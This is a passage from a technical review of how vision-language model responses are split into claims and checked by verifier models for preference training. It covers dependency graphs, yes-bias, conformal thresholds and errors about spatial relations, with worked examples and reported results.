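2. It turns each record into a yes/no question.
3. It lists the "parents" of each question, meaning the questions that need a "yes" before this one makes sense.

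The result is a directed acyclic graph, a set of questions joined by one-way arrows that never form a loop. Suppose a response to the invented photograph reads, "A man in a hat is holding a dog. A blue motorcycle stands behind him." The last column below shows the answers of an imagined verifier that mistakes the car for a motorcycle when a question assumes the motorcycle is there.

| No. | Question | Parents | Answer |
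| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Is there a man? | none | yes |
| 2 | Is the man wearing a hat? | 1 | yes |
| 3 | Is there a dog? | none | yes |
| 4 | Is the man holding the dog? | 1, 3 | yes |
| 5 | Is there a motorcycle? | none | no |
| 6 | Is the motorcycle blue? | 5 | yes |
| 7 | Is the motorcycle behind the man? | 1, 5 | yes |

Question 5 fails, so its answer affects questions 6 and 7. Cho and colleagues compare three ways of handling this:

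| Treatment of questions 6 and 7 | Rejected | Accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count both as "no" | 3 | 4 of 7 |
| Drop both | 1 | 4 of 5 |
| Ignore the graph and keep the verifier's answers | 1 | 6 of 7 |

How the pipeline counts dependent questions can change which response wins. Suppose a second response reads, "The picture shows two men, a bench and a lamp post", and neither the bench nor the lamp post exists. It has two rejected claims under every rule. If dependent questions count as "no", the motorcycle response has three rejected claims and the second response wins. If the pipeline drops them, the motorcycle response has only one and wins. Which result is better depends on whether inventing one object and describing it in detail is worse than inventing two objects without describing them.

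Philosophers disagree about a similar case. Bertrand Russell held that "The present king of France is bald" is false because it asserts that such a king exists. P. F. Strawson replied that it is neither true nor false, because without a king the question of whether he is bald doesn't arise. An evaluation follows Russell if it counts dependent questions as "no" and Strawson if it drops them.

RLAIF-V's splitting prompt produces a flat list that doesn't record which claims depend on others. For the seven claims above, its count could be anywhere from one to three, depending on how the verifier answers two questions that have no good answer. The splitter might avoid the problem by returning "A blue motorcycle stands behind the man" as a single claim, because the question "Is there a blue motorcycle behind the man?" has a clear answer, "no". Cho and colleagues object to such questions because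 a "no" doesn't show whether the motorcycle is missing or just a different colour. But for ranking responses, one clear "no" may be better than two unreliable answers.

Cho and colleagues tested the three rules on images that three generators made from 1,060 prompts. People and three vision-language models answered the questions. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model matched the human answer.

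| Model answering the questions | Count as "no" | Drop | Ignore the graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaLI | 73.8 | 71.4 | 65.2 |
| mPLUG-large | 72.1 | 69.9 | 64.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 70.4 | 68.4 | 64.0 |

Using the graph improved agreement by 4 to 9 percentage points. Part of this gain may come from the instructions, which required annotators to mark a question as invalid when the thing it asked about was missing. The rules made almost no difference to the score for a whole image. With PaLI, the rank correlation between that score and people's ratings on a five-point scale was 0.571 when dependent questions counted as "no", 0.561 when they were dropped and 0.570 without the graph.

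The second result matters more for RLAIF-V because preference training uses only the response score. It suggests that dependencies may have little effect on rankings. However, the ratings covered many different images. RLAIF-V compares two responses to the same image, and a difference of one rejection can decide which response is preferred.

Building the graph seems fairly easy for short texts. Three experts found every dependency valid in a sample of 30 prompts, and 99% were valid in an automatic check of 160 prompts. Most of the prompts were short captions, and a ten-sentence description would have more objects to distinguish.

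### Keeping track of who is who

The graph doesn't catch the other error in the motorcycle response. Questions 2 and 4 both get a "yes", one because of the man on the left and the other because of the man on the right. Both questions have the same parent, "Is there a man?", but the graph can't require that the same man satisfy both.

Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) built a metric, *PoSh*, that addresses this problem for descriptions of art. In their opening example, a painting shows a bowed figure in white cloth at the centre and a man in blue robes on the right, pouring water. In one machine-written description, the central figure pours the water. The figure and the pouring are both in the painting, but the description attaches the action to the wrong person.

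*PoSh* compares a description with one written by an expert, using only the text. A parser extracts the objects, attributes and relations from each sentence, and a coreference model then merges mentions of the same thing across sentences. If several objects have the same name, such as three women, the program collects possible identifiers from their attributes and relations, such as "woman in white". A language model checks whether each identifier matches something in the other text. The program then uses the simplest matching identifier to refer to the object when checking its remaining properties.

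This order makes added context less risky. The program tests "woman in white" before relying on it, so a wrong colour is less likely to spoil a later question about what she is holding. The same approach could work with a verifier that looks at the image. The first question would be "Is there a man in a hat?" and, if the answer is "yes", the next would be "Is the man in the hat holding a dog?" In the invented photograph, the correct answer to the second question is "no", which reveals the error.

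Art history students compared 600 pairs of descriptions. *PoSh*'s rank correlation with their judgments was 0.52 for mistakes and 0.60 for overall quality. DCScore, the metric by Ye and colleagues, reached 0.54 and 0.47. The method by Cho and colleagues had correlations near zero on these descriptions. Ananthram and colleagues note that this method has no special handling for objects that share a name, but also that it was designed for prompts of at most three sentences and checks claims against the image rather than an expert's text. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gap comes from confusing one person with another.

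The type of image matters too. In CapArena, a collection of descriptions of web images, 95% of the images show fewer than two people, so a description can rarely confuse one person with another. On the full collection, LLaVA-Critic, a much larger model that grades whole descriptions, ranked models better than *PoSh*, with a correlation of 0.99 compared with 0.93. On the 167 comparisons whose images showed three or more people, *PoSh* was slightly ahead, at 0.73 to 0.69. A test on ordinary photographs could easily miss joint satisfaction errors that are common in crowded scenes.

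### Stories and pictures within pictures

A claim about a picture within the picture only needs to be rewritten more carefully. "The poster in the shop window shows palm trees" identifies the part of the image to check. As before, the drawback is that the claim now also depends on there being a poster in a shop window.

Rewriting a story's claims can't make its invented events checkable, so it is sensible to check only what the story takes from the photograph. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, RefoMB, GPT-4 compares two responses using a long written description of the image, and the judging prompt allows responses to creative requests to add story details that the description doesn't contain. Their splitting prompt makes no such exception. It excludes opinions, but "The man came home from sea that morning" isn't an opinion, so the splitter may well list it as a fact.

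Checking claims separately didn't visibly harm creative writing in the RLAIF-V results. On RefoMB's creative test questions, LLaVA-1.5 beat GPT-4V on overall quality 6.1% of the time before RLAIF-V training and 12.1% afterwards. For OmniLMM, another open model, the figure rose from 6.1% to 18.7%. There were only 33 of these questions, and the results don't show how often the verifier rejected a harmless invention. The gains suggest that such rejections were too rare, or too evenly spread across the two responses in a pair, to outweigh the benefits of training.

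### Claims that need outside knowledge

When a claim includes a name, place or earlier event that the image can't confirm, a pipeline can reject the claim, look up the missing facts, or let the verifier abstain.

In their annotation prompt, Atabuzzaman and colleagues use "false" both for claims that the image contradicts and for claims that nobody could verify by looking at it. This fits the usual definition of hallucination, which covers both. It also means that a correct guess about the city is labeled false, just as an invented motorcycle is.

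*COVE* (2025) looks up missing facts to check captions on images that may have been taken out of their original context. It first predicts what the image shows from sources such as web captions and Wikipedia. Llama 3, a language model, then uses these predictions to judge the caption. In an analysis of 200 cases from each of two test sets, missing information sometimes left Llama 3 unable to verify all the atomic facts. Retrieved knowledge can also introduce false facts, as added context can. In the same analysis, wrong information led to wrong verdicts, particularly on accurate captions. In one test set, irrelevant Wikipedia entries caused more than half of the errors from wrong information, especially for African and South Asian images.

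Yang and colleagues' trained verifier labels each claim as supported, unsupported or undecided, and passes undecided claims to a group of larger models. This makes sense when the small verifier has low confidence about what the image shows, but asking more models to look at the same photograph won't reveal the man's name. RLAIF-V has no "undecided" label, so its verdict on the name depends on which of the two answers its verifier tends to give.

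Human labels are also less reliable for such claims. In the study by Cho and colleagues, PaLI matched people's answers on 83% of questions about whole objects but only 21% of questions about style. They attribute this partly to taste and partly to knowledge, since many people can't say what counts as the style of Studio Ghibli, a Japanese animation company. Filtering out disagreements makes a benchmark cleaner but may hide the problem, because people are likely to disagree about claims with an unclear referent or a missing fact. Yang and colleagues kept an example only if all three annotators agreed, which removed about 24% of the initial examples.

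### Leaving the response in view

A more direct solution is to let the verifier read the response. *ClaimDiff-RL* does this with a judge that sees the image, the new caption and the reference caption. For each difference between the captions, the judge decides whether the image supports the new caption, the reference, both or neither. It can tell from the caption who "he" is, and it may notice that the captions pair the dog with different men. It will find that error only if the two captions disagree about it, because the method starts from their differences.

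For detailed captions of birds, cars and dogs, Atabuzzaman and colleagues give the model that produces the correct labels the whole caption along with the claims, but they give the model under test one claim at a time. If a claim is ambiguous without the caption, the two models may interpret it differently, and the tested model can lose points for a sensible reading.

Showing the verifier the response also restores the text that Lee and colleagues left out in their isolation experiment. A verifier that reads "A man in a hat is holding a dog" may be more likely to judge that the image shows this. A compromise is to show only the claim's source sentence, or only the words that identify the referent.

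No published work seems to have tested these options for preference training on images. Such a test would give the same verifier the same claims in three forms (bare, rewritten, and with the full response) and compare its verdicts with human labels. *ClaimDiff-RL* compares its rewards with grades for whole captions, which changes both the context and the scoring method at once. The evidence that restoring context improves verdicts comes from biographies, and the evidence for dependency graphs comes from generated images.

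## Asking a vision-language model about each claim

After the splitter lists the claims, the pipeline gives each one to the verifier with the image. The verdict depends on whether the claim is true, but also on how the pipeline words the question, how it turns the answer into a verdict and how strongly the verifier tends to answer "yes".

### From claim to question

In RLAIF-V, the small language model that splits responses into claims also turns the claims into questions. Yu and colleagues give it the whole list of claims in one prompt, with instructions to rewrite each as a yes/no question without changing the tense or adding content. For example, "The man is wearing a red jacket" becomes "Is the man wearing a red jacket?" The model returns the questions as a bulleted list. If it skips or merges a claim, an error can go unchecked at this step too.

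If a claim contains "not", "no" or another negative word, the prompt requires the model to keep that word in the question. For example, "The man is not wearing a helmet" becomes "Is the man not wearing a helmet?"

Without this rule, the model might drop the "not" and write "Is the man wearing a helmet?" If the man is bareheaded, the right answer is "no", and the pipeline would reject a true claim. Keeping the "not" avoids that mistake but makes the answer ambiguous. Someone who sees a bareheaded man might say "No" (he isn't wearing one) or "Yes" (that's right). Both answers agree with the claim, but RLAIF-V counts every "no" as a rejection. Conversely, if the man is wearing a helmet, the verifier might answer "Yes, he is", and the pipeline would accept a false claim.

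Descriptions don't contain many negative claims, but answers to questions do. Yu and colleagues take some of their training prompts from question-answering datasets, where a user might ask whether there is a dog in the picture and the policy model might answer "No". The splitter would then write "There is no dog in the picture", which becomes "Is there no dog in the picture?" A safer method would be to remove the negative word, record the removal, and swap the probabilities of "yes" and "no" afterwards.

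### Other ways to ask

Several projects leave the claim as a statement and ask whether it is true. One is CapMAS, which Lee and colleagues built to correct finished captions. The table shows how four systems would present the claim about the clock from the bicycle example.

| System | What the verifier reads | Possible answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RLAIF-V | Does the clock read about 11:20? | yes, no |
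| CapMAS | True or False? The clock reads about 11:20. | true, false |
| FeedQuill | The clock reads about 11:20. Is the statement correct? | yes, no |
| IntroConformal | Based on the image, is the following statement true? Statement: The clock reads about 11:20. | yes, no |

Statements have two practical advantages over questions. The pipeline doesn't need a language model to write questions, which removes one source of error. Negation also causes less trouble, because "no" in reply to "The man is not wearing a helmet. Is the statement correct?" can only sensibly mean that the statement is wrong. These projects' results don't show which wording is most accurate, because the projects also used different verifiers and claims.

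All four formats force a choice between two answers. A pipeline could add a third, such as "The image doesn't show enough to tell". This would suit a claim like "The man is called Rui", which no photograph of a stranger can confirm. The pipeline would then need a rule for handling the third answer. Suppose the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.40, "no" 0.25 and "can't tell" 0.35. A rule that picks the most probable answer would accept the claim. But unsupported statements also count as hallucinations, and "no" and "can't tell" have a combined probability of 0.60, which is a reason to reject it. A third answer could also lead the verifier to choose "can't tell" when a detail is small or blurred but still visible.

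### Reading the verdict from probabilities

Before the verifier produces its first token, it assigns a probability to every token it could produce. RLAIF-V uses these probabilities to judge the claim, so the verifier doesn't need to write out an answer. If the probability of "No" or "no" (p_no) is greater than the probability of "Yes" or "yes" (p_yes), RLAIF-V rejects the claim.

The probabilities p_yes and p_no needn't add up to 1, because the model might also begin with another word, such as "The" or "There". If p_yes is 0.06 and p_no is 0.04, the claim passes RLAIF-V's rule, even though the probability of some other first word is 0.90. Atabuzzaman and colleagues divide p_yes by the sum of the two, which gives 0.60 here. This puts every claim on the same scale from 0 to 1, where RLAIF-V's rule rejects claims that score below 0.5, but it hides how low the combined probability of the two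 answers was.

We can apply the rule to the bicycle example, where the photograph shows a man in a red jacket to the right of three bicycles, but response A describes him as to the left of two. The probabilities below are invented and add up to 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Question | Claim is | p_yes | p_no | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is there a man? | true | 0.98 | 0.02 | accepted |
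| Is the man wearing a red jacket? | true | 0.95 | 0.05 | accepted |
| Are there two bicycles? | false | 0.58 | 0.42 | accepted |
| Is the man standing to the left of the bicycles? | false | 0.31 | 0.69 | rejected |
| Is there a brick wall behind the man and the bicycles? | true | 0.91 | 0.09 | accepted |
| Is there a clock on the brick wall? | true | 0.96 | 0.04 | accepted |
| Does the clock read about 11:20? | true | 0.62 | 0.38 | accepted |

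The verifier catches one of the two errors. Response A gets a score of −1, when a perfect verifier would have given it −2.

Reducing the probabilities to verdicts loses most of the information in them. "There is a man" and "There are two bicycles" both count as accepted, though p_yes is 0.98 for the man and only 0.58 for the bicycles. If p_yes for the bicycles had been 0.49, the response would have lost another point, while a fall to 0.58 for the man would not have changed the score. Adding up the p_no column gives 1.69, which is closer to the true number of errors than the verdict count of 1. That sum is a sensible estimate only if the probabilities are well calibrated, which they often aren't.

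### A graded score

CapMAS keeps more of this information. Lee and colleagues give each claim a hallucination score based on the gap between the probabilities of "True" and "False":

H = −log(max(p_true − p_false, ε))

Here ε is a very small positive number. A wide gap in favour of "True" gives a score near 0, and the score rises as the gap narrows. When "False" is at least as probable as "True", the gap is zero or negative and has no logarithm, so the formula uses ε instead and the claim gets the highest possible score.

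The formula here has "max" where the paper prints "min", because the printed version can't work. With "min", every claim whose gap is larger than ε would get the same score, however certain the verifier was, and scoring a claim the verifier thinks is false would require taking the logarithm of a negative number.

CapMAS treats a claim as true if H is at most a threshold π. This is the same as requiring the gap to be at least e^(−π), provided e^(−π) is larger than ε, so the logarithm changes the scale but not the order of the claims. CapMAS requires a clear margin in favour of "True", while RLAIF-V accepts any claim for which "yes" is at least as probable as "no".

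Suppose a verifier gave "True" and "False" the same probabilities as "yes" and "no" in the table. With natural logarithms, the three least certain claims would score as follows:

| Claim | Gap | H | π = 1.6 | π = 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The clock reads about 11:20 (true) | 0.24 | 1.43 | accepted | rejected |
| There are two bicycles (false) | 0.16 | 1.83 | rejected | rejected |
| The man is standing to the left of the bicycles (false) | −0.38 | maximum | rejected | rejected |

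A threshold of 1.6 catches both errors and keeps every true claim. A threshold of 1.0 also catches both errors, but it wrongly rejects the true claim about the time on the clock. The scores alone aren't enough to determine which threshold is better, so someone has to choose it using claims already known to be true or false.

### How accurate verifiers are

In 2023, Jing and colleagues compared seven verifiers on claims taken from the answers of two early vision-language models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. People had marked each claim as faithful to the image or not.

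| Verifier | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| LLaVA | 67.2% |
| BLIP-2 (FlanT5-XL) | 78.0% |
| OFA-EM | 79.4% |
| OFA | 82.4% |
| BLIP-2 (FlanT5-XXL) | 82.8% |
| mPLUG | 84.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 85.1% |

The results are mainly of historical interest, but the jump from LLaVA to LLaVA-1.5 is striking because the models came out within months of each other. At the start of 2023, asking a general-purpose vision-language model worked less well than using a smaller specialised one, but by the end of the year it worked slightly better.

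Accuracy is a poor measure for this task because most claims are true. In Saito and colleagues' data, 6.5% of GPT-5 sentences contained an error, so a verifier that accepted every sentence would be 93.5% accurate without finding any errors. Measuring performance separately on true and false claims is more useful.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues did this for five open models. Each model described photographs from MSCOCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and then judged the claims in its own descriptions. The table gives the average score (p_yes divided by the sum of p_yes and p_no) for true and for false claims. AUROC again shows how well the scores separate the two groups. Random guessing would score 50.

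| Model | Average score, true claims | Average score, false claims | AUROC | False claims accepted at 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.86 | 0.66 | 81.9 | at least 32% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.85 | 0.61 | 76.3 | at least 22% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.83 | 0.71 | 71.6 | at least 42% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.92 | 0.74 | 73.9 | at least 48% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.93 | 0.77 | 69.9 | at least 53% |

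The last column is calculated here from the paper's averages. A rejected claim scores below 0.5 and an accepted one scores at most 1. If a share s of the false claims is accepted, their average can't be higher than s + 0.5(1 − s), so s must be at least twice the average minus 1. For Qwen3-VL-8B, that minimum is 2 × 0.7654 − 1, or about 0.53. With this model and this wording, RLAIF-V's rule would accept more than half of the false claims. By the same reasoning, it would reject at most 13% of the true ones.

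The newest model has the lowest AUROC, but it isn't necessarily the worst verifier, because each model judged its own claims. A stronger model makes fewer obvious mistakes, so its remaining mistakes are probably harder to detect. All five are small models from 2023 to 2025, and the best open models of late 2026 would probably do better.

The kind of image makes only a modest difference. On photographs of specific bird species, dog breeds and car models, LLaVA-1.5 and Phi-3.5-Vision reached an AUROC of about 77. On invoices, their AUROCs fell to 73 and 68, and false claims had average scores of 0.77 and 0.76.

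### Yes-bias and calibration

A high score for false claims is consistent with yes-bias, a verifier's tendency to answer "yes" whether or not the claim is true. Language models that judge text show a similar tendency. Jain, Barkur and colleagues (2026), in *A Glance Is All You Need*, cite research from 2025 in which such judges accepted about 96% of valid outputs but flagged fewer than 25% of invalid ones. They argue that this makes judges a weak source of training signals for captions, because lenient judges miss plausible but invented details.

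The effect on a response score can be large. Suppose a verifier with those rates rejects 25% of false claims and only 4% of true ones, and a response contains nine true claims and two false ones. On average, the verifier rejects 0.5 false claims and 0.36 true ones, so about four in ten of its rejections are mistakes.

Yes-bias is different from poor calibration. A verifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often claims are true, so about 80% of the claims it gives a probability of 0.8 are true. Suppose 90 of 100 claims are true and a verifier gives every claim 0.9. It is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it can't distinguish true claims from false ones and rejects none. When errors are rare, even a well-calibrated verifier can give a false claim a high probability if it can't see the mistake clearly. The high average probability that Qwen3-VL-8B gives false claims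 therefore doesn't prove that it is miscalibrated.

This is more a problem with the 0.5 threshold than with the verifier. If false claims mostly score 0.7 and true ones mostly score 0.95, a threshold of 0.85 separates them well, while a threshold of 0.5 accepts nearly everything. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can be fairly high for a verifier whose yes/no verdicts are poor.

Another remedy is to measure how much the verifier's output depends on the image. In *Look Again Before You Abstain*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure how probable a claim's wording is under the model when it has the image, rather than asking it a question, and subtract the same measure for a black image. This removes the part that comes from plausibility alone, since a sentence like "There is a clock on the wall" may be likely with or without a picture. On 1,440 claims about whether an object was present,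 half of them false, this method raised LLaVA-1.5's AUROC from 80.8 to 83.8.

Plausible mistakes were still harder to catch. Xu and colleagues also used POPE, a benchmark that asks whether particular objects are in a photograph. With the black-image method, LLaVA-1.5 had an AUROC of 82 when the absent objects were chosen at random, but only 73 when they were chosen to be as misleading as possible. The objects that a policy model invents are probably more like the misleading ones, because models tend to invent things that fit the scene.

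### Sensitivity to wording

A verifier may also change its verdict when the question is reworded. "Are there two bicycles?", "Does the image show two bicycles?" and "True or False? There are two bicycles" all test the same claim. If the verifier scores the claim at 0.98, its verdict will probably be the same for all three wordings, but a score of 0.58 could easily fall below 0.5 with a different wording. A single verdict on a claim scored near 0.5 is therefore weak evidence of what the verifier can reliably see.

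A pipeline can test for this by asking about a claim in several ways and averaging the probabilities, or by asking about both the claim and its opposite. If a verifier gives 0.58 to "There are two bicycles" and 0.55 to "There are not two bicycles", the probabilities add up to more than 1, and yes-bias accounts for much of the verdict on the first statement. Both methods multiply the number of questions.

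### Several verifiers

Ye and colleagues ask several open vision-language models about each FeedQuill statement and combine the results to make the verdicts more reliable. This works well if the models make different mistakes. It doesn't necessarily reduce yes-bias, which Jain and colleagues report that majority voting fails to remove.

To see why, suppose that three verifiers each reject 25% of false claims and wrongly reject 4% of true ones, and that their errors are independent.

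| Rule | False claims rejected | True claims rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One verifier | 25% | 4% |
| Reject if at least two of three say "no" | 16% | 0.5% |
| Reject if any of the three says "no" | 58% | 12% |

Majority voting catches fewer false claims than a single verifier, because each verifier accepts most false claims and voting amplifies that tendency. Letting any one verifier reject a claim more than doubles the number of false claims caught but triples the number of true claims lost. Averaging the probabilities is a compromise. If three verifiers give "There are two bicycles" probabilities of 0.58, 0.55 and 0.20, a majority vote accepts the claim, but averaging rejects it because the mean is 0.44.

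The gain from a second or third model is likely to be smaller than in the table, because real verifiers aren't independent. Many open models share image encoders, language models or training data, and a bicycle half hidden behind another is hard for all of them to detect. For some claims, a different kind of checker may add more, such as an object detector for claims that something is present.

### When a model checks its own output

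The verifier can also be the model that wrote the response. Yu and colleagues tested this with OmniLMM, an open model with 12 billion parameters. Training the model on its own verdicts reduced the share of its descriptions that contained an invented object from 19.4% to 4.5% on Object HalBench, a benchmark for such errors. In a separate human evaluation, the share of responses with any kind of hallucination fell from 52.7% to 35.6%.

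This may seem odd, since the model knows no more when it checks a claim than when it wrote it. The isolation experiment suggests an explanation, since a model may reject a claim once the rest of its description is removed. Self-checking can remove errors that the earlier text caused, but it can't be expected to remove errors of perception. If OmniLMM detects only two of three bicycles, it will probably write "two" and later confirm it.

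How common these shared errors are is hard to tell. Atabuzzaman and colleagues' five models gave high scores to their own false claims, which is consistent with shared errors, but they might have scored other models' false claims just as highly. The comparison by Jing and colleagues allows a rough check because LLaVA both wrote some of the answers and served as a verifier. It correctly judged 67.3% of the facts from its own answers and 67.1% of those from InstructBLIP's. This doesn't suggest that LLaVA is especially weak at judging its own mistakes, although five of the other six verifiers were one to four points more accurate on LLaVA's answers than on InstructBLIP's. The test also doesn't separate true facts from false ones, and LLaVA was a weak verifier, so its other errors may have hidden any such weakness.

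An outside verifier can be less accurate than the model that made the claims. In experiments by Atabuzzaman and colleagues, every model judged its own claims more accurately than CLIP did. CLIP is an older model that measures how well a text matches an image, and its AUROC on Qwen3-VL-8B's claims was 51.6, barely better than guessing. Because CLIP is a weak verifier, these results don't show that self-checking is more accurate than using a second vision-language model of similar strength.

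The strength of the verifier matters. Yu and colleagues compared LLaVA-NeXT, which has 34 billion parameters, with OmniLMM as verifiers of LLaVA-1.5's responses. People judged the preferred response to be at least as good as the other in 96.7% of pairs with LLaVA-NeXT and 90.0% with OmniLMM. After training on the pairs, LLaVA-1.5 mentioned invented objects in 20.6% of its descriptions with LLaVA-NeXT as the verifier and 33.0% with OmniLMM. A 6.7-point difference in agreement thus went with a 12.4-point difference in descriptions with invented objects, though the two verifiers differ in more than size.

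### Checking all the claims in one call

Asking about every claim separately takes time. In RLAIF-V, collecting the preference data for the smaller of the two trained models took 48 hours on eight A100 graphics processors, and the training took six. Jain and colleagues timed CapMAS at 115 seconds per image, compared with about nine seconds for writing a caption. The 48 hours and the 115 seconds also include writing several responses and splitting them into claims. Still, a CapMAS caption contains about 29 claims, and each one needs its own question.

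All the claims can go into one prompt. The verification prompt for DCScore, the caption metric by Ye and colleagues, gives GPT-4o the image, a reference caption and the full set of claims. The model then processes the image only once, and it can use the other claims to identify which of two cats a claim describes.

But this gives up the main appeal of claim-by-claim checking, which is that each claim is judged in isolation. The seven claims from response A, read in sequence, are response A again in short sentences. A verifier that has just read "There are two bicycles" may be more inclined to accept claims that follow from it. Each verdict also depends on the ones written before it, so a run of "yes" answers may make another "yes" more likely. DCScore's reference caption probably offsets some of this by giving GPT-4o an independent account of the image, but a pipeline for preference training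 has no such caption.

Software can check the claims separately with less computation by storing the model's processed version of the image and reusing it for each question, so that only the short text of the claim is new. The verifier still gives one verdict per call, and no claim appears in the prompt for another.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

A threshold of 0.5 is often a poor choice. Conformal methods filter finished responses using a threshold chosen from labelled examples to limit the error rate among the accepted claims. The system keeps the claims that score above this threshold and withholds the others, which researchers call abstaining.

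Atabuzzaman and colleagues set the threshold in five steps:

1. Collect descriptions of 400 images and label every claim as true or false.
2. Have the verifier score every claim.
3. For each possible threshold, keep the claims that reach it and work out what share of the kept claims in each description is false. A description with no claims left counts as zero.
4. Average these shares over the 400 descriptions and add a safety margin, because another 400 images might give a somewhat higher average.
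5. Choose the lowest threshold for which the average plus the margin is within the target.

The margin is √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)), where n is the number of descriptions and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With n = 400 and δ = 0.1, the margin is about 0.054, so for a target of 10%, the average on the labelled examples can be at most about 4.6%.

The method tries up to 20,000 thresholds, and with so many attempts one of them may look safe by luck. Allowing for this raises the margin to about 0.124. The method therefore guarantees, with a probability of at least 90%, that the average share of false claims in the filtered descriptions is at most 17% rather than 10%.

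For LLaVA-1.5, the method set the threshold at 0.94. In the bicycle example, that threshold would keep the man, the red jacket and the clock on the wall. It would remove both false claims, but also the brick wall and the time on the clock, which are true. The real results were similar. On 100 test images, the filter removed 97% of LLaVA-1.5's false claims, and the average share of false claims among those left was 5.4%. But more than half of the claims it removed were true, and a quarter of the descriptions lost every claim. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the filter removed 79% of the false claims, but only 12% of the claims it removed were false.

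Xu and colleagues found that strict error targets lead to even more abstentions with their black-image score. To keep errors below 5% among claims that an object was present, LLaVA-1.5 had to abstain on 82% of the claims. They therefore added a second check for claims with borderline scores, in which the system examines five enlarged crops of the image and keeps the highest score.

The second look can break the guarantee, because taking the highest of several scores can raise a claim's score but never lower it, even if the claim is false. When Xu and colleagues kept the old threshold, the error rate exceeded the target in all 300 random splits of the data. When they set a new threshold using the scores from after the second look, the guarantee held. At a target of 10%, the system could then keep 32% of the claims, compared with 23% without the second look. At a target of 5%, the second look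 reduced this share from 14% to 6%, partly because the system had to allow for more possible settings.

These guarantees rest on several assumptions:

- The new images and claims come from the same source as the labelled ones. A threshold set on street scenes carries no guarantee for invoices.
- The examples are independent of one another. Claims about the same photograph are not, so Xu and colleagues use one claim per image, while Atabuzzaman and colleagues treat each description as a single example.
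- The models stay the same. After any further training, someone has to set the threshold again.
- The labels are right. GPT-5.4 labelled the claims about birds, cars, dogs and invoices, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues tested the last assumption by flipping labels at random. With 15% of the labels wrong, the threshold rose from 0.94 to 0.964 and the share of descriptions that lost every claim rose from 25% to 77%, but the error rate stayed within the target. Random mistakes make the filter too strict because they make the verifier look worse than it is. Mistakes in one direction are more dangerous, because if the labelling model also has a yes-bias, it will mark some false claims as true and the threshold may end up too low.

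The tests also cover a limited range of claims. Xu and colleagues tested claims from LLaVA-1.5's own captions, but extracted only mentions of objects and left out colours, counts and relations. Of these claims, 20.6% were false, and Xu and colleagues could keep 34% of the claims at a target of 10%.

The guarantee is of limited use for preference training. The policy model changes in every round of RLAIF-V, so its claims no longer come from the same source as the labelled ones, and each round would need new labels. The guarantee also concerns the claims that pass, while RLAIF-V's response score counts the claims that fail. A threshold of 0.94 would let few false claims pass, but it would also reject many true claims that are hard to verify, and the score would count these as errors. A threshold for ranking responses should make the number of rejections follow the number of real errors as closely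 as possible. Labelled examples can help to find that threshold too, but it will usually differ from the one that gives the guarantee.

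## Claims about relations and positions

In the bicycle example, response A puts the man to the left of the bicycles when he is to their right. A pipeline can miss this error if the splitter lists the man and the bicycles but omits the relation between them. It can also miss the error if the splitter keeps the relation but the verifier answers "yes" to "Is the man standing to the left of the bicycles?"

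### When the splitter drops the link

If the splitter returns "There is a man", "The man is wearing a red jacket" and "There are bicycles", the list looks complete because every object in the sentence has a claim. But all three claims are true, so the sentence's error about position is lost before verification begins, as happens when a split spreads one description over two people. RLAIF-V's prompt calls for facts without naming any kinds of fact, so the list includes positions only if the splitter counts them as facts.

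*FGAIF* (Jing and Du, 2024) treats relations as a separate category. ChatGPT extracts three lists of facts from each sub-sentence of a response: which objects exist, what attributes they have and how they relate to one another. LLaVA-1.5 then checks each fact against the image. For each list, the sub-sentence gets the label 1 if any fact fails, 0 if they all pass and 2 if the list is empty. Jing and Du use these labels to train three reward models, one for each kind of error.

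Separate lists would also make it easier to find a relation that the splitter dropped. If a sub-sentence contains "left of", "behind" or "holding" but its list of relations is empty, a program could send it back to the splitter. With RLAIF-V's single list, the program would first have to work out which claims are about relations.

### Why splitting helps least here

Splitting a response into claims makes the verifier's task easier because each question covers less. But "The man is left of the bicycles" can't be split further, because a claim about their relative position needs both objects. The verifier still has to find the man, find the bicycles, compare their positions and keep track of which one is supposed to be on the left.

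*Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) calls the man the target, the object whose position is in question, and the bicycles the reference. A verifier that locates both correctly but swaps these roles gives exactly the wrong answer. Swapping roles also causes errors in claims about actions. If a picture shows a cat chasing a dog, "The dog chases the cat" is right about the animals and the action but wrong about which animal is chasing the other.

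Recent models still make this kind of mistake. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, report that in most of the remaining errors, the model gives the same relation whichever object the question is about. For example, it might answer that the cup is to the left of the plate and also that the plate is to the left of the cup. The model may be confusing the roles, but it may also be locating an object badly or ignoring the reference.

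Song and colleagues tested whether models make errors because they confuse the target object with the reference object. Using synthetic scenes, they measured how a model's internal state for an object differs between the two roles, then amplified this difference while the model answered questions about photographs. The share of question pairs that LLaVA-1.6 answered correctly in both directions rose from 70.6% to 73.9%, and Pixtral's rose from 69.1% to 72.3%. Role confusion therefore seems to cause some of the errors, although amplifying the difference corrected only a small share of them.

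Cui and colleagues studied what a model relies on to distinguish left from right. The image encoder divides a picture into small patches and attaches a position code to each. The researchers mirrored these codes from left to right without changing any pixels. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then answered 93.2% of left-right questions as it does when the image itself is mirrored. Some of this effect comes from disrupting the codes in any way, since shifting them by half the grid also changed most answers. Still, the answers clearly depend on information from the encoder, and rewording or splitting a claim does not improve that information.

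Relation errors are also hard for groups of large verifiers to catch. Yang and colleagues had three models vote on claims, including Qwen2.5-VL-72B and GPT-4.1 for images, and found relations harder to check than objects, attributes or events. However, their system improved most on relations, by an average of 9.2 points across images, video and audio. They credit this gain to combining several models, but the comparison doesn't show how much splitting responses into claims contributed.

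### Whose left, and how near

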